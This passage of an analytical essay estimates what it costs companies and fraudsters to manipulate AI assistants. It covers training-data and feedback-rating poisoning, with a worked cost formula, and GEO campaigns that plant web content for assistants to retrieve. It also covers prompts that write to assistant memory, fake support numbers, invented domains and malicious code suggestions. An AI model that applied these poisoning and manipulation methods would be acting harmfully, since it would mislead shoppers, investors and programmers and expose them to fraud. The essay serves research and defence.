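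Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three used a trigger phrase to make the model write gibberish, repeat confidential text from earlier in the conversation, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and tried to make the model prefer one product to another, or believe a false claim, whoever was asking. All but the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after the later training. That exception was not due to safety training, since the models had never learned to answer harmful requests coherently. The gibberish attack still worked when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the data.

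The product attack is the one a company would care about. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in which an assistant always recommended one product over another, such as one brand of printer. Zhang and colleagues did this for 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and the poisoned models favored the chosen side more often than unpoisoned models did. However, they counted a model as favoring a product if it gave one prepared sentence a higher probability than another. Wu and colleagues found a wide gap between that sort of measure and what models write, so the effect on a shopper might be much smaller than these results suggest.

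The product attack was tested only at 0.1% of the training data, which is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the hundred product pairs shared the poison equally, each had about 600 documents, a modest amount of writing for a company. But if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, a training set of a trillion tokens would require about 6,000 documents per product, and commercial sets may well be larger.

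Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could alter 0.1% of a model's training data. They cite an estimate that someone could change at least 6.5% of the English Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an openly documented model. The estimate covers how much could be changed before a developer copied the text, not whether a company would be willing to vandalize Wikipedia.

Published pages may also bring in customers through retrieval long before anyone trains a model on them, whereas a rating brings in no money until training on it changes the weights.

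### The price of an account

Someone who prefers to manipulate a model through ratings needs accounts. Many online services text a code to a new customer's phone, partly to check that the customer is a person. Vendors get around this check by keeping thousands of SIM cards, receiving the codes and selling them, usually for less than a dollar each.

Researchers at Cambridge track these prices for more than 500 services in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. Japanese numbers cost $4.93 and Australian ones $3.24, because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers must show photo identification. When the researchers used purchased codes to verify American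 Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the first vendor charged $0.26 per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services it covers and puts a typical phone verification at around 50 cents. But an attacker may not have to pay this for a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's help page *What does phone verification look like?* says the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. It asks for one only when a customer creates a first API key, the password that lets a program use OpenAI's models. An attacker would still need email addresses, and internet addresses varied enough that the accounts did not look like one person. The Cambridge prices do not cover these.

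Ratings from a new free account may have little effect on the model, though, because a developer that wanted to protect its training data could ignore ratings from new accounts or give more weight to those from paying customers. CostBench's *OpenAI pricing verification*, a third-party check from June 2026, lists paid individual ChatGPT plans at $8, $20, $100 and $200 a month. A month of the cheapest plan costs 16 times as much as a typical phone verification.

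An account with a good history can cost even more. The security firm DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a website selling Google advertising accounts with "high trust" for between £5 and €300. These are asking prices for a different product, and the buyers mostly want to run scam advertisements. Still, the listings suggest that a market in trusted accounts will form where a company trusts some accounts more than others.

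The remaining cost is labor. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a social media post, or roughly five cents each. That is a crude estimate of the price per message to a model, but it is the best one at hand. Writing a prompt and rating the reply takes more effort than posting a stock comment, though a program could do much of it.

### From $33 to $100,000

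The set-up cost in the break-even condition can now have some content. Let *n* be the number of poisoned ratings that must reach training, and *q* the share of the attacker's ratings that get past the developer's filters. Each account costs *g* and supplies *k* ratings. Each message costs *w*, and a share *e* of messages draws the answer the attacker wants to reward. Then

C = (n / q) · (g / k + w / e).

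The table applies this to three invented campaigns. In all three, *w* is five cents, *e* is 0.43 (the rate at which GPT-5 gave the planted answer), and *q* is 1, which assumes that the developer filters out nothing. The numbers of ratings come from Hillel and colleagues' experiments on small models.

| | Strengthen an existing habit | Plant a new claim | Plant it from paid accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
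| Poisoned ratings (n) | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ratings per account (k) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Price per account (g) | $0.50 | $0.50 | $20 |
| Cost of accounts | $10 | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| Cost of messages | $23 | $581 | $581 |
| Set-up cost (C) | $33 | $3,081 | $100,581 |

The $33 estimate is almost certainly too low for a commercial assistant. It depends on the developer training on a set as small as the one in the laboratory and accepting ten ratings from each of 20 new accounts without suspicion. It also leaves out what Brindlewater would have to pay someone who understands training, and that person would probably want to practice on an open model first.

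With the middle figure, Brindlewater would do better than under the $5,000 guess. If 5,000 ratings raised its share of recommendations by two percentage points for 60 days, it would make a profit of about $2,500. That is a big assumption, because in the experiment those ratings were half of everything the model trained on, and nobody outside the companies knows what effect they would have among millions of others.

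The cost depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training data. The results on documents and on false news suggest a fixed number, but those attacks used either a trigger phrase or a choice between two statements. If a developer trained on a million ratings and an attacker had to poison a tenth of them to plant a new claim, the 100,000 poisoned ratings would cost about $62,000 at the middle column's prices. Brindlewater would then lose money however long it waited between releases.

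### What the filters would catch

The least certain number in the formula is *q*. If only one poisoned rating in 20 survived the developer's filters, the middle campaign would also cost about $62,000. Brindlewater could break even at 60 days only if more than about 55% of its ratings got through.

Developers publish very little about this filtering, since a description would help attackers. Bowen and colleagues observed some of it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models on poisoned data through the company's customer fine-tuning service. OpenAI's systems detected that GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, had learned to answer harmful requests, and disabled both models. When the poisoned examples instead taught hostility to Joe Biden, OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini but allowed GPT-4o, although it had become about as biased as the test could measure.

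A slanted opinion may therefore be harder to catch than an obviously dangerous answer, and a false claim about water filters would be milder than either. The comparison is limited because those checks protect a service where customers change private copies of a model. A company choosing which ratings to use for everyone's model has more reason to be careful and can see who sent each one.

Wu and colleagues tried two published methods of finding poisoned examples by their text alone. One flags oddly worded prompts, and the other flags answers that a partly trained model predicts poorly. When limited to flagging at most 5% of clean examples, each method caught few or none of the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones, and Wu and colleagues note that a filter might do better by flagging the most ordinary examples instead.

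However, a company can check more than the text, including the account's age, payment record, internet address and everything else its owner has asked. Two hundred accounts that all want to talk about the same obscure jug filter would be easy to spot if anyone looked. An attacker could hide them by having each account hold dozens of ordinary conversations, but this could easily become the main expense. At five cents a message, 50 extra messages per account would add $2.50 to the 50 cents that the account itself cost.

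None of these experiments changed a commercial model that other people were using. Hillel and colleagues told major developers about the vulnerability they found, but they do not claim that anyone has exploited it. The nearest precedents are the GPT-4o update, which involved no manipulator, and the attempts on Gmail's spam filter, whose effect is unknown. A manipulator who wanted to know *q* for a real assistant would have to pay for an attempt and see whether the answers changed.

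## Companies promoting their own products

A company that wants assistants to recommend its products can hire a firm that does generative engine optimization (GEO). It can check the assistants' answers a week later to see whether the money was well spent, without waiting for a model's next release. Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) reports that seven in ten medium-sized and large companies in China have put GEO in their marketing budgets. A company would need a reason to think that changing a model's weights would be better than GEO.

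### What GEO firms sell

GEO firms sell influence over the pages that an assistant finds when it searches the web. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps this trade in China, where clients pay vendors whose networks of accounts publish articles on sites that assistants read. The assistants then draw on those articles when people ask what to buy.

Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) quotes Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry association in Beijing, as saying that a vendor checks its work by asking the assistants about a type of product before starting and again after publishing its articles. If the brand was missing the first time and appears the second time with the description the client wanted, the vendor has basically delivered. Clients also look at whether the mention is favorable and whether it still appears when the question is reworded.

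This is a weak test, because an assistant can answer the same question differently on different days and the brand might have appeared anyway. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers invented brands in 80 unusual product categories and put the products on live web pages for assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini to rank. Products of the same brand had identical specifications and almost the same price, and only their descriptions and reviews differed, so a difference in rank should come from the wording. A real manufacturer has no identical product to compare with, and neither test measures sales.

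The business is much the same in the United States. Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* describes First Page Sage, whose clients include many little-known makers of products such as industrial fittings and hot tubs. To get ChatGPT to name a client's hot tub as the best for sciatica, the firm places praise for it on at least ten websites, most of which belong to the firm's other clients. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, says that AI now accounts for 44% of his clients' referrals on average, though companies that pay for AI visibility are not typical. He also says the firm could not get ChatGPT to stop describing one client as Chinese, because major news outlets had already reported where the company came from.

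Vendors in China distinguish "white hat" GEO from "black hat" GEO. Song and Wang (2026) interviewed nine vendors for *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* and describe white-hat work as publishing good material in a form that assistants can easily use. Black-hat vendors invent experts, reports and rankings, and flood small websites and personal accounts with poor or false articles. Each article costs from a little over ten yuan to several tens of yuan, or a few dollars at most. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the only thing that matters is whether any of the information is untrue, including information that flatters the client.

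By that test Brindlewater's pages would be fabrication, because its jug filter does not remove lead. Other cases are less clear. Chen (2026), in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*, spoke to a leading vendor that said it followed the rules and checked every article for false information. It also offered to bury complaints about a client, such as slow service, under batches of positive articles. Even if each article were accurate, a shopper would still be misled.

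Nobody has a good measure of the size of this market. Lv, in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, reports that iiMedia Research expects Chinese companies to spend 94.2 billion yuan on GEO in 2026. Chen cites a Frost & Sullivan forecast of a little over 18 billion yuan for the same year. The two research firms probably define GEO differently, but even the lower figure is about $2.6 billion.

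### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every 15 March, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, airs an evening show exposing dishonest businesses. The 2026 show included GEO. Chen describes how someone in the industry bought software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and a "black hole-level" battery. The software wrote more than ten articles about the band, with invented customer praise and scores, and posted two of them.

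Two hours later the insider asked an assistant about the Apollo-9 by name, and the assistant repeated the invented features and said the band would suit older people. This was an easy test, since presumably nothing else on the web mentioned the product. The program then published eleven articles over three days, including eight supposed expert reviews and two industry rankings. When the insider asked for a smart health band without naming one, two assistants placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. Chen does not say how many assistants the insider tried, so two could be most of them or a small minority.

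World Journal's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* points out that the method contaminated the pages that assistants read without breaking into the models. According to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, ByteDance said its assistant, Doubao, was unaffected, and Alibaba said the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model was unaffected. Even if Alibaba is right, its assistant could still have recommended the band. World Journal also carries a reply from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, that includes the words "as an AI model", so a reporter may have questioned the chatbots rather than the companies.

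Other journalists got a similar result at the same time. Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026) relays an investigation by The Paper, a Chinese news site, whose reporters paid a GEO firm 100 yuan (about $14) to promote a cosmetic clinic that did not exist. Half a day later, an assistant ranked it first among reliable clinics in a district of Wuxi and credited it with a 22-year history. Real companies have done this too. Beijing Youth Daily reports that a little-known liquor brand used small websites to claim that it outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, and several assistants then included it in their top-ten lists.

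News stories cannot show how often GEO works, because reporters who want to expose the trade have little to publish when an attempt fails. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai recorded failures as well as successes in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They chose sites that ten AI search tools already cited often and posted articles there from ordinary accounts. The articles covered three subjects: an invented concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers then asked each tool the same questions every day for a week.

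Eight of the ten tools cited the posts about the concept. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* reports that Grok linked to them in 30 of 32 answers and ChatGPT in 7 of 20, counting only from the day each tool first cited a post. Over the whole week, at five questions a day, ChatGPT linked to the posts in about one in five answers. Fewer answers repeated the details that the researchers had made up (53% for Grok, 10% for ChatGPT and none for Perplexity).

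The posts on the other subjects mostly failed with the four tools that rely on English-language websites. None of the four cited the keyboard posts, and only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 11.4% of its answers. Unlike the concept, the keyboard had to compete with existing writing about real products. But the researchers changed the subject, the competition and the kind of question at the same time, so they cannot tell which made the difference. Invented products can still get into ChatGPT's answers, though. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who got it to recommend a fake deodorant brand over real ones.

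Where the posts appeared also mattered more than how many there were. For five little-known holiday destinations, a post on a site that the tools often cited always beat a post on a site they rarely cited. In the worst case, 40 posts on a website the researchers ran themselves drew no citations in a week. Much of what vendors provide is probably access to accounts on sites that the tools often cite. The Fudan team bought one package for $14, and the vendor put up 13 posts in about 28 minutes from accounts that already had a history. Doubao cited one of the posts within an hour, but a single purchase is not enough to estimate a success rate.

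### Twenty-six extra sales

Most customers want more than a trial. Lv reports that one vendor quoted 3,600 yuan (about $520) to promote one keyword for a quarter, and promised that the client's name would appear in several assistants' recommendations within seven working days. According to China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, three-month subscriptions on shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any assistant.

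In the break-even condition, the cheapest subscription has a set-up cost of $520 and no upkeep, and N·Δ·a·L is the number of extra sales that it brings in. If the company makes $20 on each sale and faces no penalties, it profits when

N·Δ·a·L > 520 / 20 = 26.

That is about two sales a week. If recommendations rose by two percentage points and one in a hundred led to a purchase, as guessed for Brindlewater, the company would need about 1,450 relevant questions a day. Vendors promise far more than a two-point rise. If the subscription took a brand from appearing in no answers to appearing in half of them, 58 questions a day would be enough.

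A company with a higher margin needs fewer sales to break even. At a margin of $200 a sale, it would need three in the quarter. Wang told Beijing Youth Daily that the most eager customers include sellers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics, which have high profits and loose standards, and small and new brands that cannot afford to advertise on the large platforms.

None of these reports includes sales figures, so we can only guess how likely a recommendation is to lead to a purchase. Mims gives some reason to think the chance is not tiny. People who reach a website from ChatGPT are more likely to complete a purchase than people who arrive from Google, and some who read a recommendation buy the product later without following a link. Even so, a company can afford to lose $520 on a failed experiment, and it will know by the end of the quarter whether the experiment worked.

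### Answers for investors

Some vendors sell the same service to companies that want to influence investors. Caixin's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) covers these services. The details here come from the article's AI-generated summary, which may contain errors. A GEO executive describes meetings where listed companies, their public relations firms and vendors decide, before financial results come out, what assistants should tell investors about those results. The vendors then publish material to match. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter (roughly $7,250) and guarantee that 80 to 90% of investors who ask an assistant about the results will see the preferred version.

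That guarantee comes from the people selling the service, and a client would struggle to check it because only the assistants' developers can see what investors ask. It is still easy to see why a client might pay the price. If favorable answers kept the shares of a $1 billion company 0.1% higher, its shareholders would be $1 million better off on paper, at least for a while. The possible penalties are presumably also larger, since misleading investors is more serious than exaggerating the merits of a wristband.

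Changing the weights of a periodically retrained model would be almost useless for this purpose. Investors ask about a company's results mostly in the days after it publishes them, and the model would not start repeating the company's preferred version until its next release, months too late.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Companies have also begun to manipulate assistant memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links from email traffic.

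All 31 were real businesses, in finance, health, law, food, software and other fields, and one sold security products. Most of the examples were instructions to treat a site as an authority, but the most aggressive put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that added such buttons to websites. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to increase traffic from AI.

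Microsoft did not measure sales or estimate how many people clicked. It found that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behavior reported earlier. The 50 prompts came from only one part of the web's traffic, so the real number of companies could be much higher.

The companies in the study were established businesses with reputations to lose, but they secretly tried to influence an assistant once doing so took no more effort than installing a plugin. The attempt cost almost nothing, so one extra sale would pay for it. Many of them may have thought of it as ordinary marketing. Fu told Beijing Youth Daily that many people in the GEO trade do not believe they are breaking the law. If poisoning a model's feedback became as easy, companies like these would probably try that too.

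### What changing the weights would add

Unlike a claim promoted through GEO, a claim in a model's weights could appear in answers written without a search, persist after the company stops paying, and leave no reference for a shopper or regulator to follow. The break-even condition can give a rough monetary value for the first advantage.

Suppose either method raised recommendations of Brindlewater's filter by two percentage points for 90 days. The table uses the earlier guesses of 20,000 questions a day, one sale for every hundred recommendations and $40 profit per sale. The weights column assumes that Brindlewater gets 5,000 poisoned ratings into training at the low prices calculated earlier, and that the ratings have the desired effect.

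| | GEO | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on extra sales | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Set-up cost | $520 | $3,081 |
| Upkeep | $0 | $4,500 |
| Expected penalties | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net gain | $12,880 | $5,819 |

The GEO column assumes that the assistant searches the web for every question. If it searched for only half of them, GEO would earn half as much from sales and be about as profitable as changing the weights. If it searched for 30% of them, GEO would gain $2,800. Changing the weights would then be the better choice only if the attempt had more than about a 70% chance of working. The published experiments don't support that much confidence about a commercial assistant. An assistant is also likely to search when people ask which product to buy, because they tend to want current models and prices.

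The delay is a problem for vendors as well as clients. A GEO firm can promise a listing within seven working days, and the client can check by asking an assistant. A firm that offered to poison an assistant's feedback would have nothing to show until the next release, and even then it could not prove that its ratings had caused any change. Clients would find it hard to tell a competent firm from a fraudulent one. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* reports that many early GEO tricks, such as hiding text in documents, no longer work now that developers retrain their models from scratch less often. Tricks that work through search seem to have replaced those that depended on training.

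Changing a model's weights would also help different companies from those that most want help. In the Fudan experiment, the subject with no competition was the easiest to get into answers through search. Poisoned ratings, however, strengthen what a model already says far more easily than they add anything new, so they would best suit well-known brands, which have reputations to protect.

A GEO campaign may change a model's weights anyway, because developers also train on web pages. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that he worries about "synthetic consensus", in which models retrieve, cite and then train on many copies of one invented claim until it seems to have independent support. Zhang and colleagues' product experiment suggests that such text can slightly shift a model's preferences,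 at least in small models. A company that already pays for GEO may get this effect at no extra cost, so it has little reason to buy 5,000 ratings as well.

Makers of programming tools may be an exception, because a software company's own staff may use Cursor every day. If they kept accepting code that relied on the company's product, their ordinary work would supply favorable feedback. The model's suggestions could change within hours, and a model that could already write such code would need little feedback to write it more often. Nobody has reported a company doing this on purpose, and it would be hard to tell deliberate promotion from programmers using the tools they know.

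Ordinary sellers have a history of manipulating feedback. Shopping sites use customers' ratings to help decide which products to show first, and some sellers pay for false ones. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from GALA, an international network of advertising lawyers, explains that China's unfair competition law covers fabricated transactions and the manipulation of reputations. A seller who already buys five-star reviews is unlikely to have moral objections to buying a thumbs up for a language model's answer.

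Companies get more for their money from a fake review than from a fake rating of an assistant's answer. The review appears beside the product straight away, where it can persuade shoppers even if it never affects the product's ranking, and the seller can see the resulting star rating. Ratings of an assistant's answers are stored privately, and customers never see them. The history of fake reviews is therefore good evidence that companies would be willing to poison an assistant's feedback, but much weaker evidence that they would find it worth the money.

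### Advertising and the law

Paid advertising inside assistants would give companies a legal way to get the same exposure. An advertiser knows what it has bought and when the ad will appear, and can stop paying if nobody responds. A developer that sells placements would also have a commercial reason to act against companies that get them without paying.

Advertising would not remove the temptation, though, because a recommendation that readers take for the assistant's own judgment is worth more than a labeled advertisement. Tian Feng, a former head of an AI company's research institute quoted in Sing Tao Headline, argues that people are on their guard when a search result is labeled as advertising and relax when an assistant seems neutral. Small brands might also be priced out of the placements, as they already are on the large Chinese platforms. Advertising would probably do more to restrain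 large companies, which can afford it and have more to lose from a scandal, than to restrain companies like Brindlewater.

The law is a less certain restraint. According to GALA, most Chinese authorities and commentators think existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights already cover GEO that relies on fabrication. But Chen quotes a lawyer, Shen Cheng, who says the law does not yet settle whether feeding content to an assistant counts as advertising. He compares the situation with paid search results before the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer who spent nearly 200,000 yuan at a hospital he had found near the top of a Baidu search. After his death, China required search engines to label paid results as advertisements.

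Chinese regulators have acted, but they have not said how much of their effort went into GEO. In April 2026 the country's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, with data poisoning among its targets. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by July the agency had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts. Those totals also cover unregistered models, missing labels on AI-generated content and other offenses. China Media Project notes that officials discuss "AI poisoning" as an ideological threat as well as a consumer problem, which may make them more persistent than a consumer problem alone would.

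The trade has survived so far. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the CCTV program had made more people aware of it, and that vendors who used to offer to influence answers now called the service "source management". Fu thinks there have been few cases because they require knowledge of law, media and technology that local officials are still acquiring. Lian adds that evidence is hard to preserve, since an assistant that gives a distorted answer today may give a normal one tomorrow. Outside China, Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, so a company that breaks them could lose ordinary search traffic.

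Because GEO costs so little, enforcement greatly affects how many sales a company needs to break even. With the cheapest subscription, an expected penalty of $1,000 would raise that number from 26 to 76. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20,000 penalty would raise it by only one, because the expected penalty would be $20.

Shen thinks that a GEO firm that floods an assistant with false information may be competing unfairly with the assistant's developer, and the same argument seems to apply to a company that poisons the assistant's feedback with false ratings. The developer would have records of every account involved, and the brand named in the poisoned answers would probably belong to the company responsible, unless a rival had planted the name to cause trouble.

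## Fraudsters and malware distributors

Fraudsters would be harder to identify than companies that plant their own names in an assistant's answers, because fraudsters use somebody else's name. If an assistant gives out a false number for an airline's support line, the airline knows nothing about it, and the person who answers the phone has no brand to protect.

Fraudsters are in much the same position as email spammers were. They can buy accounts from the same vendors as everyone else and host pages on other people's machines, as Storm's operators sent mail from other people's computers. But fraudsters take more from each victim. The average pharmacy order in the Storm study was about $100, while recent fraudsters have taken, or tried to take, between $800 and $4,500 from people who trusted an assistant's answer. Fraudsters can therefore make money from very few victims, but that doesn't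 mean they would go to the trouble of changing a model's weights to find them.

### Phone numbers and login pages

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) measures how often assistants send people to fraudsters. In June 2026 the firm, which sells protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 49) contained a malicious link. One Copilot answer listed a fake Wells Fargo login page first. Netcraft did not measure how many customers would have entered a password.

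Netcraft ran a similar test in 2025 on assistants that did not search the web, and found that 34% of the sites in their answers did not belong to the right brand. Most of those were unclaimed or parked addresses that the models had made up, which a fraudster could have taken over. By 2026 the bad links led to live sites that attackers controlled. Netcraft attributes the change to assistants now searching the web and having to judge unfamiliar pages on the spot. In its tests, the risk now comes from the pages assistants retrieve rather than from the models' weights.

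Fake phone numbers reach people in the same way. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) describes how Marcia Hannon searched Google for Swiss International Air Lines' number to rebook a flight for six travelers in their 70s and 80s. She reached a man who emailed her an authorization form with the airline's logo. After she signed it, a merchant with no connection to the airline tried to charge her $4,500, but American Express blocked the charge. DCOD's *Google AI Overviews désormais utilisé pour des arnaques* (2026) relays an earlier case from *Wired*, in which an American businessman lost nearly $800 when he tried to reach the cruise line Royal Caribbean.

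Hannon did not remember which website the number came from. When The Points Guy's columnist repeated the search, Google's AI Mode gave a fraudulent number and cited a hacked page of the University of California, Merced. Other numbers came from hacked pages of Rutgers University, a fertility clinic and a US government health office. According to Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026), Google said that it is strengthening its spam defenses and that users should report suspicious results.

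Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an especially unpleasant version, which targeted people looking for a number to report fraud. The security company Aurascape had reported in December 2025 that assistants' answers contained fake support numbers. The largest campaign so far may be one researchers call Dark Sourcery. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, it has used the names of more than 370 brands on tens of thousands of pages, though the number of victims is unknown.

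So many people do this because it is easy to break even. Suppose customers of one airline ask assistants for its phone number 1,000 times a day, and a fraudster's number appears in 1.7% of the answers, which is Netcraft's rate for links. That makes 17 answers a day. If one in 20 readers (a guess) loses $800, the fraudster takes $680 a day, before paying whoever answers the phone. By comparison, Brindlewater needed 20,000 questions a day to earn $160.

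Retrieval suits this fraud because its web pages and phone numbers are short-lived. The Points Guy found that fraudulent numbers can stay in Google's results for days or weeks after a website's owner removes the page. A fraudster who wanted a model to learn his number in training would have to keep it working from the developer's last crawl until the model's release (about four months for GPT-6 Astra), while victims reported it to their banks.

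A fake phone number would also be hard to plant. Hillel and colleagues needed far more effort to plant a new claim through ratings than to strengthen an existing habit, and a fake number is a new claim that competes with a real one the model may have already learned. The number is useless if the model gets one digit wrong.

### Addresses that models make up

Fraudsters can exploit a model without changing its weights. Language models sometimes produce plausible web addresses that do not exist, and anyone can register such an address and wait for visitors. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, calls this "phantom squatting". It sent 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small commercial models, which produced 2.1 million different web addresses. Security databases already listed 13,229 of these (0.61%) as malicious, mostly for spreading malware, and about 250,000 of the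 domains were unregistered.

Unit 42 then watched for people registering the domains on its list. One phishing site appeared at an address that the researchers had flagged 23 days earlier. They take this as evidence that criminals are exploiting models' mistakes, which is plausible but unproven, since a fraudster might think of the same likely name for a bank's website without a model's help. Unit 42 also designed its questions to draw out false addresses, so its rates are weak evidence of how often models give them in everyday use.

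If fraudsters are deliberately registering web addresses that models invent, they have found the cheapest way to benefit from a model's weights. The developer has already trained the model, so the fraudster pays only for a domain name, and the mistake lasts as long as the model stays in service. Netcraft, though, expects attackers to rely more on generative engine optimization (GEO) than on invented addresses. It is probably right about login pages, because an assistant that looks up a bank's website has less need to guess the address.

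People who spread malware have other cheap options that start working within days. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites* reports Microsoft's finding that attackers have got AI tools to recommend malicious downloads. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes nine months of incidents in which attackers used shared AI conversations, small public apps and search ads to reach people looking for AI tools.

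### Suggestions that programmers run

Programmers depend heavily on strangers' code and services. They download packages of ready-made code from public collections and connect their programs to outside services by web address. If a coding assistant suggests a malicious package or address, a programmer who uses it may give a thief access to everything the program can reach.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading platform that offered no official way for programs to connect. He fixed errors in the script over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. The code sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent service. Within 30 minutes after he ran the finished version, someone had emptied the wallet of about $2,500.

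The thieves had published instructions for their service on several sites that programmers trust, including GitHub and Stack Exchange. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports that Netcraft's 2025 research found attackers using the same approach. They backed a fake service with credible supporting material so that coding assistants would pick it up.

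Chen and colleagues measured how often language models put malicious addresses in the code they write. They collected 28,570 web pages from databases of known scams, had language models turn each page into a request a programmer might make, and gave the requests to four models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four original models. The share of these requests that again led to malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1.

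Chen and colleagues warn that the higher figures come from a deliberately hard test and do not estimate what programmers usually get. Some requests in that test named a scam website. The 4.24% figure does not estimate what programmers usually get either, because every request started from a scam page, and most programming has nothing to do with the subjects that scammers choose.

The result does suggest that fraudulent addresses can get from a web page into the weights of a commercial model. It also weakens the argument that frauds are too short-lived to reach a model this way. The service that robbed the man in 2024 was still running in August 2025, under a slightly different address. Chen and colleagues also found fraudulent sites that the databases had missed, and database maintainers confirmed 62 of them. Because the models' training data ended before August 2024, the researchers conclude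 that these sites had probably been active for more than a year.

That conclusion assumes that the models learned the addresses from scam pages. But Unit 42 found malicious addresses that criminals had registered only after the release of the models that produced them, so those models must have made the addresses up. Models may also have made up the addresses of some of the 62 sites. The 2024 theft is better evidence of what planted pages can do, since the thieves had clearly spread their instructions beforehand.

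These thieves needed only to publish text, and sending ratings as well would have taken extra work. Netcraft sees a realistic possibility that attackers will start to target training data in the near to medium term. If they do, publishing text is the most likely method.

### Insecure habits

Even when everything an assistant suggests is genuine, it can be dangerous if it regularly leaves out a security check, because the programs it helps to write will have a weakness that criminals can exploit later. The natural way to cause this is to influence the model's weights, since a request for routine code may not trigger a web search that would find a planted page. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, this was also the kind of change that ratings produced most easily, because the model already knew the pattern. The weakness stays useful to criminals for years, because programs often outlast the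 assistant that helped to write them.

For a thief, though, the income from an insecure habit would be uncertain. A malicious package or address sends victims to its owner, so the share *s* in the break-even condition is close to 1. An insecure habit creates an opening that any criminal can use, so the group that paid to create it might have to share the benefit, as the spammers who attacked Gmail's filter did with other spammers. The group would also have to find out which programs had the weakness and how to make money from each one.

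The two kinds of target also differ in how easily others can counter the attack. Whoever runs a public collection can delete a malicious package, and the model's suggestion then points to something that no longer exists, even if the model keeps making it. An omission has to be fixed separately in each of the thousands of programs that contain it.

Insecure code is also common. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, which found security weaknesses across many kinds of programming task. Since Δ counts only the increase, a manipulator would be working to add to a supply that criminals already have. An ordinary thief can look for existing weaknesses instead. Adding one makes more sense for someone who wants a particular weakness in particular places and can wait, such as a state's hackers.

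Cursor updates its model so often that a group of thieves could see within hours whether their feedback had changed one of the model's habits. But honest programmers also give plenty of feedback on common security checks.

### Prices the attacker has bet on

In the third scheme, which needs no website or phone number, the fraudster buys cheap shares, spreads good news about them, and sells to the people who believe it. Spammers did this by email on a large scale. Because share trades are public, researchers could measure the results without seeing the spammers' accounts.

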